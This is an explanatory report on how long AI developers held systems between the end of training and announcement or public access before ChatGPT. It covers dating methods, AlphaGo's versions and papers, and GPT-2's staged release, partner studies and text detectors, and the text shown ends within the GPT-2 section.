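# How long AI systems took to go from training to release before ChatGPT: AlphaGo, GPT-2, GPT-3, AlphaFold, Gopher and DALL-E 2

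## What is being measured, and how the dates are found

A release lag is the time between when a developer finishes training an AI system and when other people hear of it or can use it. Between 2015 and 2022, DeepMind in London (part of Google) and OpenAI in San Francisco built six systems: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; GPT-2, GPT-3 and Gopher, which write text; AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins; and DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Some stayed inside the laboratory for weeks and others for a year or more, and a few were never released in a form that outsiders could run. All six came before ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI opened to the public on 30 November 2022, so their lags could serve as a baseline for judging how long developers have held systems back since then.

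Release dates are mostly easy to find, but developers seldom published the date training ended, so for several of the six systems it can only be narrowed to a range of dates.

### What training produces

All six systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that a training algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. Training produces a very long list of numbers, the final weights. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help.

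Each lag in this report starts on the date when the developer stopped training the version it later showed or released. The choice of starting point matters because training has stages. In today's general-purpose models, pre-training takes weeks or months and produces a "base model" with broad abilities. Post-training, or fine-tuning, then adapts the base model to a use, and developers alternate it with tests until they are satisfied with the results. After that comes work other than training, such as building an interface and adding filters for harmful content. A lag counted from the end of pre-training is therefore longer than one counted from the end of fine-tuning, even for the same model and the same release.

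### Why the wait matters

The developer's staff can run a model the day it is finished. Nobody else can, and they won't know it exists if the developer hasn't disclosed it. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, gives the example of image generators that produce photorealistic pictures of any scene. People who don't know that such a generator exists have less reason to distrust images, so whoever has access to it can fool them.

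When a company keeps a system internal, outsiders lose more than knowledge of it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that users find faults in a released system and companies often fix them, while a system that stays internal never gets this scrutiny. A mid-2026 essay, *Beware delaying public deployment*, adds that a large gap between what a company has and what the public has makes the technology more likely to advance faster than society can understand and react to it.

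METR concedes that secrecy about a model gives some protection against thieves. Holding a model back can also give more time to people who would have to defend against its misuse. But Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a restriction delays only those who have no other route to the same ability. If well-funded attackers can steal or build a substitute sooner than ordinary defenders can, the wait hurts the defenders more.

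Most of this writing concerns systems far more capable than any of the six. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) analyse only highly advanced systems with broad abilities, and they think small, specialised ones are much less likely to do severe harm. AlphaGo, for example, endangered nobody while only DeepMind knew about it. But the more modest point about information still applies to 2015–2022. During the lag, outsiders formed their expectations of AI without knowing what already existed.

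### The milestones

Seven dates mark a system's passage from the laboratory to the public.

| Milestone | The date on which... |
|---|---|
| Data cutoff | the developer stopped collecting the material that the model learned from |
| End of training | the developer stopped training the version that it later showed or released |
| First internal use | staff beyond the team that built the system first used it, as far as the evidence goes |
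| Announcement | the developer first stated in public that the system exists, by paper, blog post or match |
| First outside access | selected people outside the developer could first run the system |
| Open access | anyone eligible could use the system without an invitation or a waitlist |
| Publication of weights | anyone could download the weights and run the model independently |

Outside access is often through an API (application programming interface), which lets users send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. The developer can monitor use and shut the service down, but it cannot recall weights once they are published. Commey treats obtaining a model and being able to use it as separate events, because a large model is of little use without the hardware to run it. The last two dates in the table therefore record when access became available, and actual use may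 have come later.

The order in the table is the usual one, but it can change. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic, is a recent example with good dates. According to Anthropic's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests, staff received an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour internal review. Anthropic took "snapshots" of the model at various points in training and ran most of the published tests on the final one, so staff were using the model before it was finished. Outside groups, including government organisations, tested it before the card appeared on 7 April, so some outsiders had access before the announcement. Anthropic did not follow this with general access, but gave the model to a limited number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. *Beware delaying public deployment*, written about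 four months after staff received the early version, still counted the model as unreleased.

Anthropic announced the model 42 days after first using it internally, and open access came more than four months after that first use. Either figure is a correct answer to how long Anthropic held the model back, though neither starts from the end of training. A statement such as "the laboratory had it for six months" is ambiguous unless it names the two milestones.

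Internal use has the least settled definition of the seven. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, prefer to count models that do "privileged" work inside the company, such as AI research, writing training code or generating training data, whether or not customers can use the same model. Neither definition suits the older systems very well, because availability inside a company leaves few records and a program that plays Go does no privileged work. Documented use by staff outside the team that built the system is a cruder test, but the surviving evidence can sometimes meet it. This test gives only the latest possible date for first internal use, since earlier use may have gone unrecorded.

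Some systems never reach the lower rows of the table. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) allows that a company may use a model internally before releasing it, or only ever use it internally. In the second case, we can only give a minimum for the lag to access, which grows each day.

### Why a match or a paper is an announcement and not access

When a Go program plays a professional on camera, the public learns that it exists and roughly how strong it is. But the developer still runs the program on its own machines, on a date it has agreed to, and spectators cannot set up their own positions to look for its mistakes.

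A paper gives more detail, but readers still see only the results its authors chose to print, and they cannot question the model. This applies both to journal articles, which other scientists have reviewed, and to preprints, which authors post online before any journal has accepted them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system is in practice. A reader of the paper therefore knows less than a user of the system, sometimes much less.

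Entering a system in a blind competition, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold, is closer to giving outsiders access to it, because the organisers choose the problems. But the developer still runs the system and submits the answers.

An outside group with enough money and skill can also replicate a model by following its paper and training an equivalent one. A replication shows when the ability spread, but it doesn't change the date of access to the original.

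### Two lags and a range of dates

This report mainly uses two intervals, both starting at the end of training. The lag to announcement ends when the system was announced, and measures how long outsiders did not know about it. The lag to access ends when outsiders could run the system. Each lag to access needs a label saying whether it refers to selected testers or everyone, because the two dates can be months apart.

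Suppose training ended on an unknown date $T$, no earlier than $a$ and no later than $b$, and that the release, of whichever kind, came on a known date $r$. The lag is $r - T$. It is shortest if training ended as late as possible and longest if training ended as early as possible:

$$r - b \;\le\; r - T \;\le\; r - a$$

In an invented example, training ended between 1 March and 1 April, the developer announced the system on 1 June, and anyone could use it from 15 December. The lag to announcement is 61 days counting from 1 April and 92 counting from 1 March, and the lag to open access is 258 to 289 days. Both ranges are 31 days wide because the end of training is uncertain by 31 days. That uncertainty is a third of the longest possible lag to announcement but only about a ninth of the longest possible lag to open access, so a vague training date makes short lags much more uncertain, relative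 to their length, than long ones.

The two releases were exactly 197 days apart, from 1 June to 15 December, whenever training ended. Both lags start from the same unknown day, so subtracting one range from the other as if they were independent would wrongly give a gap of 166 to 228 days.

Sometimes the release date is uncertain too. If it fell between $c$ and $d$, and $c$ is later than $b$, the lag is between $c - b$ and $d - a$. If the invented announcement were dated only to June, the lag to announcement would be 61 to 121 days. If the public could not yet use a system on date $d$, the lag to open access is at least $d - b$, with no upper limit.

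Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic for incubation periods. A patient usually knows when symptoms began but can narrow the infection only to a range of possible days. In *Flexible Bayesian estimation of incubation times*, Gressani, Torneri and colleagues (2024) therefore give each patient a minimum incubation time, counted from the last possible day of infection, and a maximum, counted from the first possible day.

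This report gives both ends of the range rather than the midpoint. In *Comparison of incubation period distribution of human infections with MERS-CoV*, a study of a respiratory virus, Virlogeux, Fang and colleagues (2016) warn that using the midpoint overestimates incubation periods, whose distribution tends to have a long tail of slow cases. With 149 patients, they had enough data to fit statistical curves instead. Six AI systems are far too few for that, and no one knows what shape the distribution of release lags has.

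### Which evidence to trust

The first source is the date on which a journal received a manuscript, which many journals print. The results in that manuscript must have come from a model that already existed, so the received date gives $b$, the latest date on which training can have ended. The journal, not the developer, records this date at the time of submission. However, authors can add results from a newer version of the model before publication, and the received date does not cover those.

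Competition deadlines are nearly as good, for the same reasons. The version of a system that produced an entry must have finished training by the day the entry was submitted, though the team may keep changing the system between entries.

Developers' own statements, in papers, blog posts and documentation, are the only evidence likely to say explicitly when training ended. They rank lower because the developer has an interest in how the events are presented and because the wording is often loose. For example, "We trained the model in the autumn" may refer to pre-training alone. Insiders' recollections, in interviews or posts years afterwards, rank lower still, because people remember periods of months as shorter than they were and may recall the first impressive result instead of the final version. These recollections are sometimes the only evidence of when a system was first used internally.

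The last kind of evidence is a data cutoff, such as the one OpenAI published for GPT-2. It shows only that training ended after that date, so it gives $a$ but never $b$. Even the cutoff may be hard to determine. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) tested language models against successive versions of the same sources. It found that the point where a model's knowledge effectively stops often differs drastically from the cutoff its developer reported, and that it varies between sources within one model. *LLMLagBench* (2025) looks for the point where a model's answers about events deteriorate, and it could place the earliest probable cutoff for xAI's Grok-4 only in "late 2024". The basic inference still holds, because a model that has learned about an event must still have been in training after it.

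The publication date is also evidence, though weak. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of several thousand models, dates them by publication and cautions that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the announcement. Using a publication date in the formula makes $b$ equal to $r$, so the minimum lag is zero.

When there are several pieces of evidence about one system, $a$ is the latest of the "not before" dates and $b$ is the earliest of the "not after" dates. If $a$ falls after $b$, either one of the sources is wrong or two of them describe different models, which is the more common explanation for systems that went through many versions.

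## AlphaGo, 2015 to 2018: private matches, journal papers and no release

DeepMind built four main versions of AlphaGo between 2015 and 2017, and nobody outside the company ever ran one. Each version has its own lag, so the dates below refer to specific versions. The gap between what DeepMind had built and what it had made public is clearest for the fourth version, AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind submitted a paper about it to the journal *Nature* in April 2017, used a different version to play the world's top-ranked human in May, and did not reveal Zero until October.

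### How DeepMind trained the first version

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Dean explains in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026) that a game lasts around 150 moves, with around 250 choices at each, so no computer can search every continuation. AlphaGo used neural networks to choose which moves to consider and to evaluate the resulting positions. DeepMind described the training in its first *Nature* paper, and Plaat lists how long it took in the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

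The team first trained a "policy network" to predict the moves of strong human players, using almost 30 million positions from games on an internet server. After three weeks of training, it predicted the player's move correctly 57% of the time, against a previous record of 44%. Without looking ahead, it won 11% of its games against Pachi, an open-source Go program.

The policy network then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and after each game the training algorithm made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. This self-play took one day and consisted of 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million games. The improved network won 85% of its games against Pachi.

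The team then trained a "value network" to judge positions by predicting the winner of a game from a single position. The improved network played another 30 million games against itself to produce the training data. The team used only one position from each game, because positions from the same game are so similar that a network trained on all of them might memorise games instead of learning to judge positions. This stage took a week on 50 GPUs, the graphics chips that most laboratories use to train neural networks.

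During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks in a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from the current position, the program follows a line of moves, favouring those that the policy network rates highly, those that have turned out well so far and those it has seldom tried. When it reaches a new position $s$, it estimates the chance of winning as

$$V(s) = (1-\lambda)\,v(s) + \lambda z, \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

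Here $v(s)$ is the value network's estimate and $z$ is the result of playing the game out to the end with a much faster, cruder policy. The program adds the combined estimate to the running average for every move on the line and starts again. When its time is up, it plays the move it explored most often.

The search used the imitation network to suggest moves, even though the self-play network was stronger. DeepMind guessed that the imitation network considered a wider range of good moves. The value network was trained on the self-play network's games, so training of the complete system ended when the value network was ready.

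The three stages add up to 29 days if they ran one after another without a failed attempt. Developing the method took longer, but once DeepMind had it, the company could train a new version in as little as a month. Two public appearances several months apart could therefore easily involve different programs.

### The closed match and the first paper

DeepMind invited Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional (the scale runs to 9), to its London office. He played AlphaGo there "behind closed doors" from 5 to 9 October 2015, according to *AlphaGo*, the post in which DeepMind's Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the system. AlphaGo won all five games, becoming the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap.

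The public learned of the match on 27 January 2016, when *Nature* published the paper. The version that played the last game had finished training by 9 October 2015, so the lag to announcement was at least 110 days. If DeepMind did not change the program between games, the minimum is 114 days, counted from the first game. There is no firm earliest date for the end of training, so the maximum lag is unknown.

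*Nature* is usually said to have received the manuscript on 11 November 2015. This date is less well supported than the other two, but the lag does not depend on it, because the program already existed by the time of the match. If the date is right, 33 of the 110 days passed before submission and the other 77 with the journal.

The few people outside DeepMind who knew about AlphaGo during that time included Fan Hui and the journal's editors and reviewers. Other experts still thought a program this strong was about ten years away. They were judging from existing programs, which played like good amateurs. AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 499 of 500 games against the best of those programs.

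### Lee Sedol, Master and Ke Jie

On the day of the announcement, DeepMind also said that AlphaGo would play Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the previous decade. The public match took place in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016, and AlphaGo won four games to one. Google covered it game by game in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016).

The program that played in Seoul was a different version from the one that had beaten Fan Hui. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) compare the versions on the Elo scale, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. The ratings in the table are approximate readings from their charts. TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.

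| Version | Earliest dated evidence | When the public learned of it | Hardware for play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Closed match, 5–9 October 2015 | 27 January 2016 | 176 GPUs | 3,100 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Seoul match, 9–15 March 2016 | During the match | 48 TPUs | 3,700 |
| AlphaGo Master | Online games from 29 December 2016 | 4 January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,800 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Paper received 7 April 2017 | 18 October 2017 | 4 TPUs | Over 5,000 |

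The newer version gained about 600 points between October and March, so it should win about 97% of games against the older one. DeepMind would presumably have used the stronger program against Fan Hui if it had been ready, so training of the Lee version ended between 9 October 2015 and the first game in Seoul. Its lag was between 0 and 152 days, which is too wide a range to show how long DeepMind held the finished program.

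On 29 December 2016, an account called Magister, later Master, began playing professionals on Go websites. It won 60 games in a row, and DeepMind acknowledged on 4 January 2017 that the player was AlphaGo. During the six days before that announcement, professionals could play against the program but had no access to the program itself. If DeepMind took its best version to the Seoul match, Master finished training between that match and its first online game, so the announcement came 6 to 295 days after training ended.

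DeepMind also used Master for its last match, against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. AlphaGo won all three games, on 23, 25 and 27 May 2017. The first was 145 days after Master's first online game, and the program may have changed in between. Hassabis and Silver (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo's next move* that AlphaGo had played millions of games against itself since the Lee match "to continually improve". The Ke Jie match therefore doesn't give a more precise date for the end of Master's training than the online games do.

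### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. It started from random play and trained by playing itself, using tree search to pick each move. After each round of games, the network was adjusted to better predict the moves the search had preferred and the winner of each game. The improved network made the next searches better, which produced better games to learn from. A single network replaced the earlier policy and value networks, and the search no longer played games out to the end.

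DeepMind reported two training runs of AlphaGo Zero. The first lasted three days. The program surpassed the Lee version, which had trained for several months, after 36 hours, and beat it by 100 games to 0 at the end of the run. The second run used a larger network and lasted 40 days. The program reached Master's level after about 21 days, and its final version beat Master by 89 games to 11.

The main evidence for when this happened is the dates that *Nature* printed with the paper. A reader copied them into a Go forum thread, pookpooi's *AlphaGo second paper released* (2017), the day after publication or soon afterwards. The journal received the paper on 7 April 2017, accepted it 159 days later on 13 September, and published it online 35 days after that, on 18 October, for a total of 194 days.

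The same reader noticed that 7 April was before the Ke Jie match. When that match ended, the manuscript had been with *Nature* for 50 days. Hassabis and Silver wrote that day that they planned to publish "one final academic paper later this year", about making the algorithms more efficient and more general. They did not mention a program that had taught itself from nothing, and some journalists assumed the paper would be about Master.

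It is less clear whether DeepMind already had a program stronger than the one Ke Jie faced. The three-day version had beaten only the Lee version, and the 40-day run needed about three weeks to catch up with Master, so the answer depends on when that run took place. The journal's dates do not establish this, because DeepMind could have added the run during review. *Nature* did not publish reviewers' reports in 2017, so outsiders cannot compare the first manuscript with the final one.

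The 40-day run could have finished before the paper was submitted on 7 April. It would have had to start by 26 February, nearly eight weeks after Master's last online game. But the published paper presents the run after the three-day results, as a later step, which would also fit an addition made in revision. Hassabis and Silver called the Wuzhen match the "highest possible pinnacle" for AlphaGo as a competitive program. That would be an odd description if a stronger version was already finished, though they may have been thinking of the opponent rather than the program's strength.

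The two runs therefore need separate figures. The three-day run was almost certainly in the first manuscript, because it supports the paper's central claim that a program can learn Go without human examples, so its lag to announcement was at least 194 days. The 40-day run has the same minimum if it was also in that manuscript. If DeepMind added it later, the results must still have been ready when the paper was accepted on 13 September, so the minimum falls to 35 days.

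### AlphaZero and AlphaStar

On 5 December 2017, 48 days after the Zero paper, DeepMind posted the preprint *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). It introduced AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. The reviewed paper appeared in *Science* 367 days later, on 7 December 2018. The preprint counts as the announcement, so AlphaZero's lag does not include that year. The work changed considerably between the two papers. The Go training run lasted 34 hours in the preprint and 13 days in *Science*, and the main match against the chess program Stockfish grew from 100 games to 1,000. *Science* therefore describes a later version of the program, which the preprint cannot be used to date.

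DeepMind took less time to reveal AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II, and did not wait for a journal. AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each in private matches in December 2018. DeepMind showed recordings in a broadcast on 24 January 2019, 36 days after the match with Komincz. During the broadcast, Komincz played live against a newer version, which had to move its view around the map as a human does, and he won.

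### What outsiders received

DeepMind published detailed papers but neither the code nor the weights of any AlphaGo version. According to press reports collected in pookpooi's thread, Hassabis expected that outside researchers could reproduce parts of AlphaGo Zero from the paper. Plaat's textbook still lists the code as unpublished. The version that beat Fan Hui has therefore gone more than eleven years without public access.

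After the Ke Jie match, DeepMind released 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, ten a day, and in October it put games by Zero online. Shi Yue, a former world champion, said the first set was like nothing he had ever seen. In December 2017 DeepMind added a teaching tool based on Master, which gave the program's estimated chances of winning for about 6,000 opening sequences. Players could look up only what DeepMind had already computed, and still could not run AlphaGo on positions from their own games.

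To do that, they needed a replication. The first AlphaGo paper led to few open attempts, which *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) attributes to the difficulty of getting hundreds of thousands of games by masters. This can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind had taken its games from an internet server, and by May 2017 the Chinese company Tencent and the Japanese DeepZenGo team had built very strong programs with similar methods. But those programs were not open source. AlphaGo Zero made replication simpler by removing the need for human games, though replication still took a great deal of computing.

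The Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero, an open version of the method, on 25 October 2017, one week after the paper. This only began the replication, because the program started with only the rules of Go and volunteers had to donate GPU time to train it.

At the beginning of May 2018, Facebook released ELF OpenGo, a finished substitute for AlphaGo, with its trained weights. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) says it trained for two weeks on 2,000 GPUs, far more than a hobbyist could afford. Using the trained networks was much easier. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) notes that they also worked in Leela Zero's software, and that Leela Zero learned partly from data produced by the stronger ELF networks. ELF went on to beat top professionals 20 games to 0.

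Anyone with suitable hardware could then run a superhuman Go program, about six and a half months after the Zero paper and two years and seven months after the Fan Hui match. By early 2019, training one had also become easier. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* introduced KataGo, another open program, which learned about 50 times as efficiently as ELF by its author's estimate.

### Why DeepMind waited

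Peer review and publication took up most of the two longest waits that can be dated. A journal sends a manuscript to other scientists, who check it and may ask for more experiments. The authors revise it, and after acceptance the journal edits and schedules the paper. This process took all 194 days for AlphaGo Zero and, if the submission date usually given is right, 77 of the 110 days for the first AlphaGo.

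DeepMind could have made its results public during peer review, as it did with AlphaZero, when it posted the preprint and review continued for another year. If it had done the same with AlphaGo Zero on 7 April, the public would have known about the program before the Ke Jie match. But *Nature* asks authors not to seek press coverage of work it has yet to publish, and DeepMind wanted its Go results to be news. The journal also hoped to "stimulate the debate about transparency in artificial intelligence" by publishing the work as peer-reviewed research, one of its editors told PBS in *Google artificial intelligence beats champion at world's most complicated board game* (2016).

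Matches determined the other dates. DeepMind revealed the victory over Fan Hui and the challenge to Lee Sedol on the same day, about six weeks before the games in Seoul. A match needs an opponent, a venue and a broadcast, and these arrangements explain why each version reached the public when it did. The date of a match is a poor guide to when training ended, because the developer can keep improving the program until play begins.

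There is little sign that DeepMind held AlphaGo back for the reasons developers now give for withholding a system. It was not preparing a Go product for sale, and its announcements did not mention misuse. Hassabis and Silver hoped that other developers would use the final paper to build strong Go programs of their own, which suggests that DeepMind was not worried about what people might do with them.

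None of this explains why DeepMind kept the code and weights private after publishing the papers. The Go software developer Anders Kierulf offered a plausible answer in *Highest Possible Pinnacle?* (2017), on the day AlphaGo retired. He rejected DeepMind's stated reason for ending the matches, pointing out that AlphaGo could still have tried giving strong players a handicap. He thought Go had been a testbed for DeepMind's learning algorithms, with easily measured results and an endless supply of data. On that view, DeepMind had what it wanted once the algorithms worked, and releasing a Go program would have meant extra work for little benefit to its research.

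## GPT-2, 2018 to 2019: internal use, staged release and replication

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It published the smallest of the model's four versions that day and the largest on 5 November, 264 days later. OpenAI said it delayed the larger versions because it feared misuse, and it treated the delay as a public experiment. DeepMind had kept AlphaGo's weights private without explaining why. The nine months of GPT-2's release are well documented, but there is little evidence about the time before the announcement except the memories of OpenAI staff, so the end of training is much harder to date than later events.

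### What OpenAI built

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. To generate text, a program gives the model an opening, picks one of the likelier next words, adds it to the text and repeats. According to OpenAI's launch post, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages, or about 40 gigabytes of text. It chose pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, provided other users had given the link at least three points. The data stops at the end of 2017.

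The four versions differ in their number of parameters, also called weights. The smallest has 124 million and the largest about 1.5 billion, more than ten times as many as GPT, which OpenAI released in 2018.

Researchers often score language models by perplexity. If a test text has $N$ words, and the model gave the $i$-th word a probability of $p_i$ from the words before it, the perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

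A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain as one choosing among 20 equally likely words, so a lower score is better. On WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 scored 17.48, against a previous record of 18.3. The improvement was modest, but GPT-2 had no special training on Wikipedia, while earlier record-holders had often trained on the kind of text used in the test.

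The change was easier to see in what GPT-2 wrote. In the best-known sample, OpenAI gave it two sentences about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued with several paragraphs of a news story, including an invented biologist from the University of La Paz, but mistakenly gave the unicorns four horns. OpenAI disclosed that it had picked its samples by hand. About half of GPT-2's attempts were reasonable on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit, but the results could be poor on technical subjects.

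OpenAI said people might misuse such a model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abusive posts. People already wrote such material by hand, and the worry was that GPT-2 would make it cheaper to produce.

### Inside OpenAI before the announcement

The fullest account of this period is Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis about how AI researchers share work that may be risky. He conducted 42 interviews with 37 people between 2019 and 2021 and gave most of them pseudonyms. He did not have free access to OpenAI's internal discussions, so his account of these months depends on what staff chose to tell him.

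A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, said the company was developing GPT-2 during 2018 and many people there tried it out. He said OpenAI made almost all of its release decisions this way. People were unsure whether to worry about "deep fakes for text", and some told him not to release the model before the American midterm elections that November. Around December or January, he used GPT-2 to write fake news about Brexit and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and was startled by how good it had become. He posted samples for his colleagues with the number of attempts each had taken, which he thought alarmed them more.

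The remarks about the midterms show that people at OpenAI were using some version of GPT-2 before the vote on 6 November 2018, so internal use began at least 100 days before the announcement. The finished model may not have existed by then. Shevlane writes that the concerns grew as the model became more capable during training, and Cameron's surprise in the winter suggests that he was using a better version than the one he had known. It is also unclear which of the four sizes he was using in the airport.

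This account relies on one person's memory of events more than a year before his interview, which apparently took place in 2020. Another OpenAI interviewee also mentioned misinformation around the 2016 and 2018 elections as part of the background to the decision, which makes the account more plausible but does not help date it.

Without Cameron's account, the evidence shows only that training of the full model ended after 2017 and before the announcement. The model's training data runs to the end of 2017, and the announcement reported its test results. The lag from the end of training to the announcement was therefore between 0 and 409 days.

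If Cameron remembers correctly, and if the version that people discussed before the midterms was still unfinished on the day of the vote, training ended between 6 November 2018 and 14 February 2019, at most 100 days before the announcement. The November date is only a rough limit, since the warnings could have come in the summer and OpenAI could have finished a better version by October. After training, OpenAI still had to test the model, write a paper, collect comments on drafts of its post and brief journalists, which must have taken days and probably took weeks.

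Competition may have shortened the wait. On 29 January 2019, Google researchers published a post about Transformer-XL, a related language model design, and listed writing realistic, long articles among its "exciting potential applications". Cameron and his colleagues took this to mean that Google was working on the same thing and would release it in the usual way. OpenAI announced GPT-2 16 days later. Cameron said the post influenced their thinking, because they wanted to frame the discussion before anyone else began it, but he did not say that it determined the date.

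### A misleading date in the model card

OpenAI's *GPT-2 model card* (2019), a short description that accompanied the weights, gives a more exact date. In August 2019 the card listed the "model date" as spring 2019, and in November OpenAI changed this to February 2019.

Neither is a reliable training date. The full model cannot have finished training in the spring, because OpenAI had already published its results in February. If training ended in February, OpenAI had less than two weeks for testing and writing before the announcement. The card does not define "model date", so OpenAI may have entered the announcement date, which was also in February. Only the data cutoff on the same line, which OpenAI left unchanged, helps to date the training.

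### Four releases in nine months

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February, it published a paper, the weights of the smallest model and code for generating text with it. It withheld the training data, the training code and the three larger models, then released those models one at a time.

| Version | Parameters | Count first announced | Weights published in 2019 | Days after announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
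| Small | 124 million | 117 million | 14 February | 0 |
| Medium | 355 million | 345 million | 1–5 May | 76–80 |
| Large | 774 million | 762 million | 20 August | 187 |
| Full | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 5 November | 264 |

OpenAI later corrected its first parameter counts, so "117M" and "124M" in writing from 2019 refer to the same model. OpenAI did not give a day for the May update, but wrote in it that staff would be at the ICLR conference "next week". ICLR opened on 6 May 2019, so the release came in the first five days of the month.

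If training ended between 6 November 2018 and 14 February 2019, OpenAI published the full weights 264 to 364 days later. With the wider range of possible end dates, the lag was 264 to 673 days. OpenAI released the small model to everyone on the day it publicly announced GPT-2, so how long it held GPT-2 back depends on the model size.

Some outsiders had the full model before November. In May, OpenAI said it was sharing the two largest versions with partners who would study them. Journalists may have used GPT-2 earlier. Shevlane found complaints from researchers in February that reporters had been able to try it before scientists could. The complaints do not make clear which version the reporters used or whether they ran it themselves, so May is the earliest well-supported date for outside access to the full model.

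OpenAI's posts suggest that it worked out the schedule for releasing GPT-2 as it went along. In February it said that it was not releasing the trained model and would discuss the strategy again in six months. It did not promise larger versions or give a date for the full one. It first called the process a "staged release" in May, and by November it was referring to its "original staged release plan". Later accounts often describe the whole sequence as deliberate from the start. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), for example, says that OpenAI hoped the small release would buy time for testing, for preparing against misuse and for society to adapt, which fits the reasons OpenAI gave.

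### What OpenAI learned during the wait

In May OpenAI began looking for outside groups to study the models, and by August it had four partners. Cornell University studied whether people believe text generated by GPT-2, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well software can detect that text. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use the model.

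*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the experiment, summarises the agreement that partners signed. A partner could use the model only for an approved project and had to report on the project's progress every four weeks. It also had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds. Each agreement took a long time to negotiate. According to Shevlane, one of Cameron's colleagues had warned in April that OpenAI was nowhere near having enough research to make good release decisions.

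Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain ran the Cornell experiment, which tested whether readers believed GPT-2's writing. They gave GPT-2 the first one or two paragraphs of a *New York Times* article and had it write a continuation. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the newspaper.

The readers saw only the best samples, which a person had chosen beforehand. Solaiman and colleagues describe the selection inconsistently. In one footnote they report that the experimenters kept the most readable three or four of every 20 texts, and in another the best two or three of 25, so readers saw between 8% and 20% of what the model had written. OpenAI defended this as a simulation of real disinformation campaigns, whose staff would also choose their best material. The 72% therefore measures what a person can do with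 GPT-2's help, and is a poor guide to what would happen if the model filled a website unattended.

Kreps and McCain then repeated the study without human selection. A script removed texts with obvious flaws, such as stray advertisements, and readers rated the rest for clarity, accuracy and believability. The combined score out of 10 was 6.07 for the medium model, 6.72 for the large one and 6.91 for the full one. Many readers noticed errors and explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible.

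OpenAI drew different conclusions from the two rounds. In August it said that results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models. In November it said that the new scores made it more inclined to release the full model, because the gain over the large model was so small. But the gain was small partly because OpenAI was comparing the full model with one it had already released. The full model scored 0.19 points above the large one and 0.84 points above the medium one, which had been the largest public version until August. A developer that compares each new version only with its last release can gradually release a model that it would have hesitated to release all at once.

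OpenAI trained programs to tell GPT-2's text from web pages in the same collection as its training data. The test used equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A simple program that looked at single words and pairs of words was right 88% of the time for the small model and 74% for the full one. When GPT-2 chose only from the 40 most likely words at each step, which makes its writing more predictable, the simple program's accuracy rose to 97% for the small model and 93% for the full one. A more elaborate detector, which OpenAI built from the language model RoBERTa, identified the full model's text with about 95% accuracy.

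A detector with 95% accuracy is less useful than it sounds, because most of the posts it flags can still be written by people. If 10,000 of a million posts on a website came from GPT-2, and the detector were right about 95% of posts of either kind, it would correctly flag 9,500 GPT-2 posts but also flag 49,500 by people. About five in six flagged posts would therefore be false positives. OpenAI thought that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. At 99.9%, about nine in ten flagged posts in this example would be from GPT-2.

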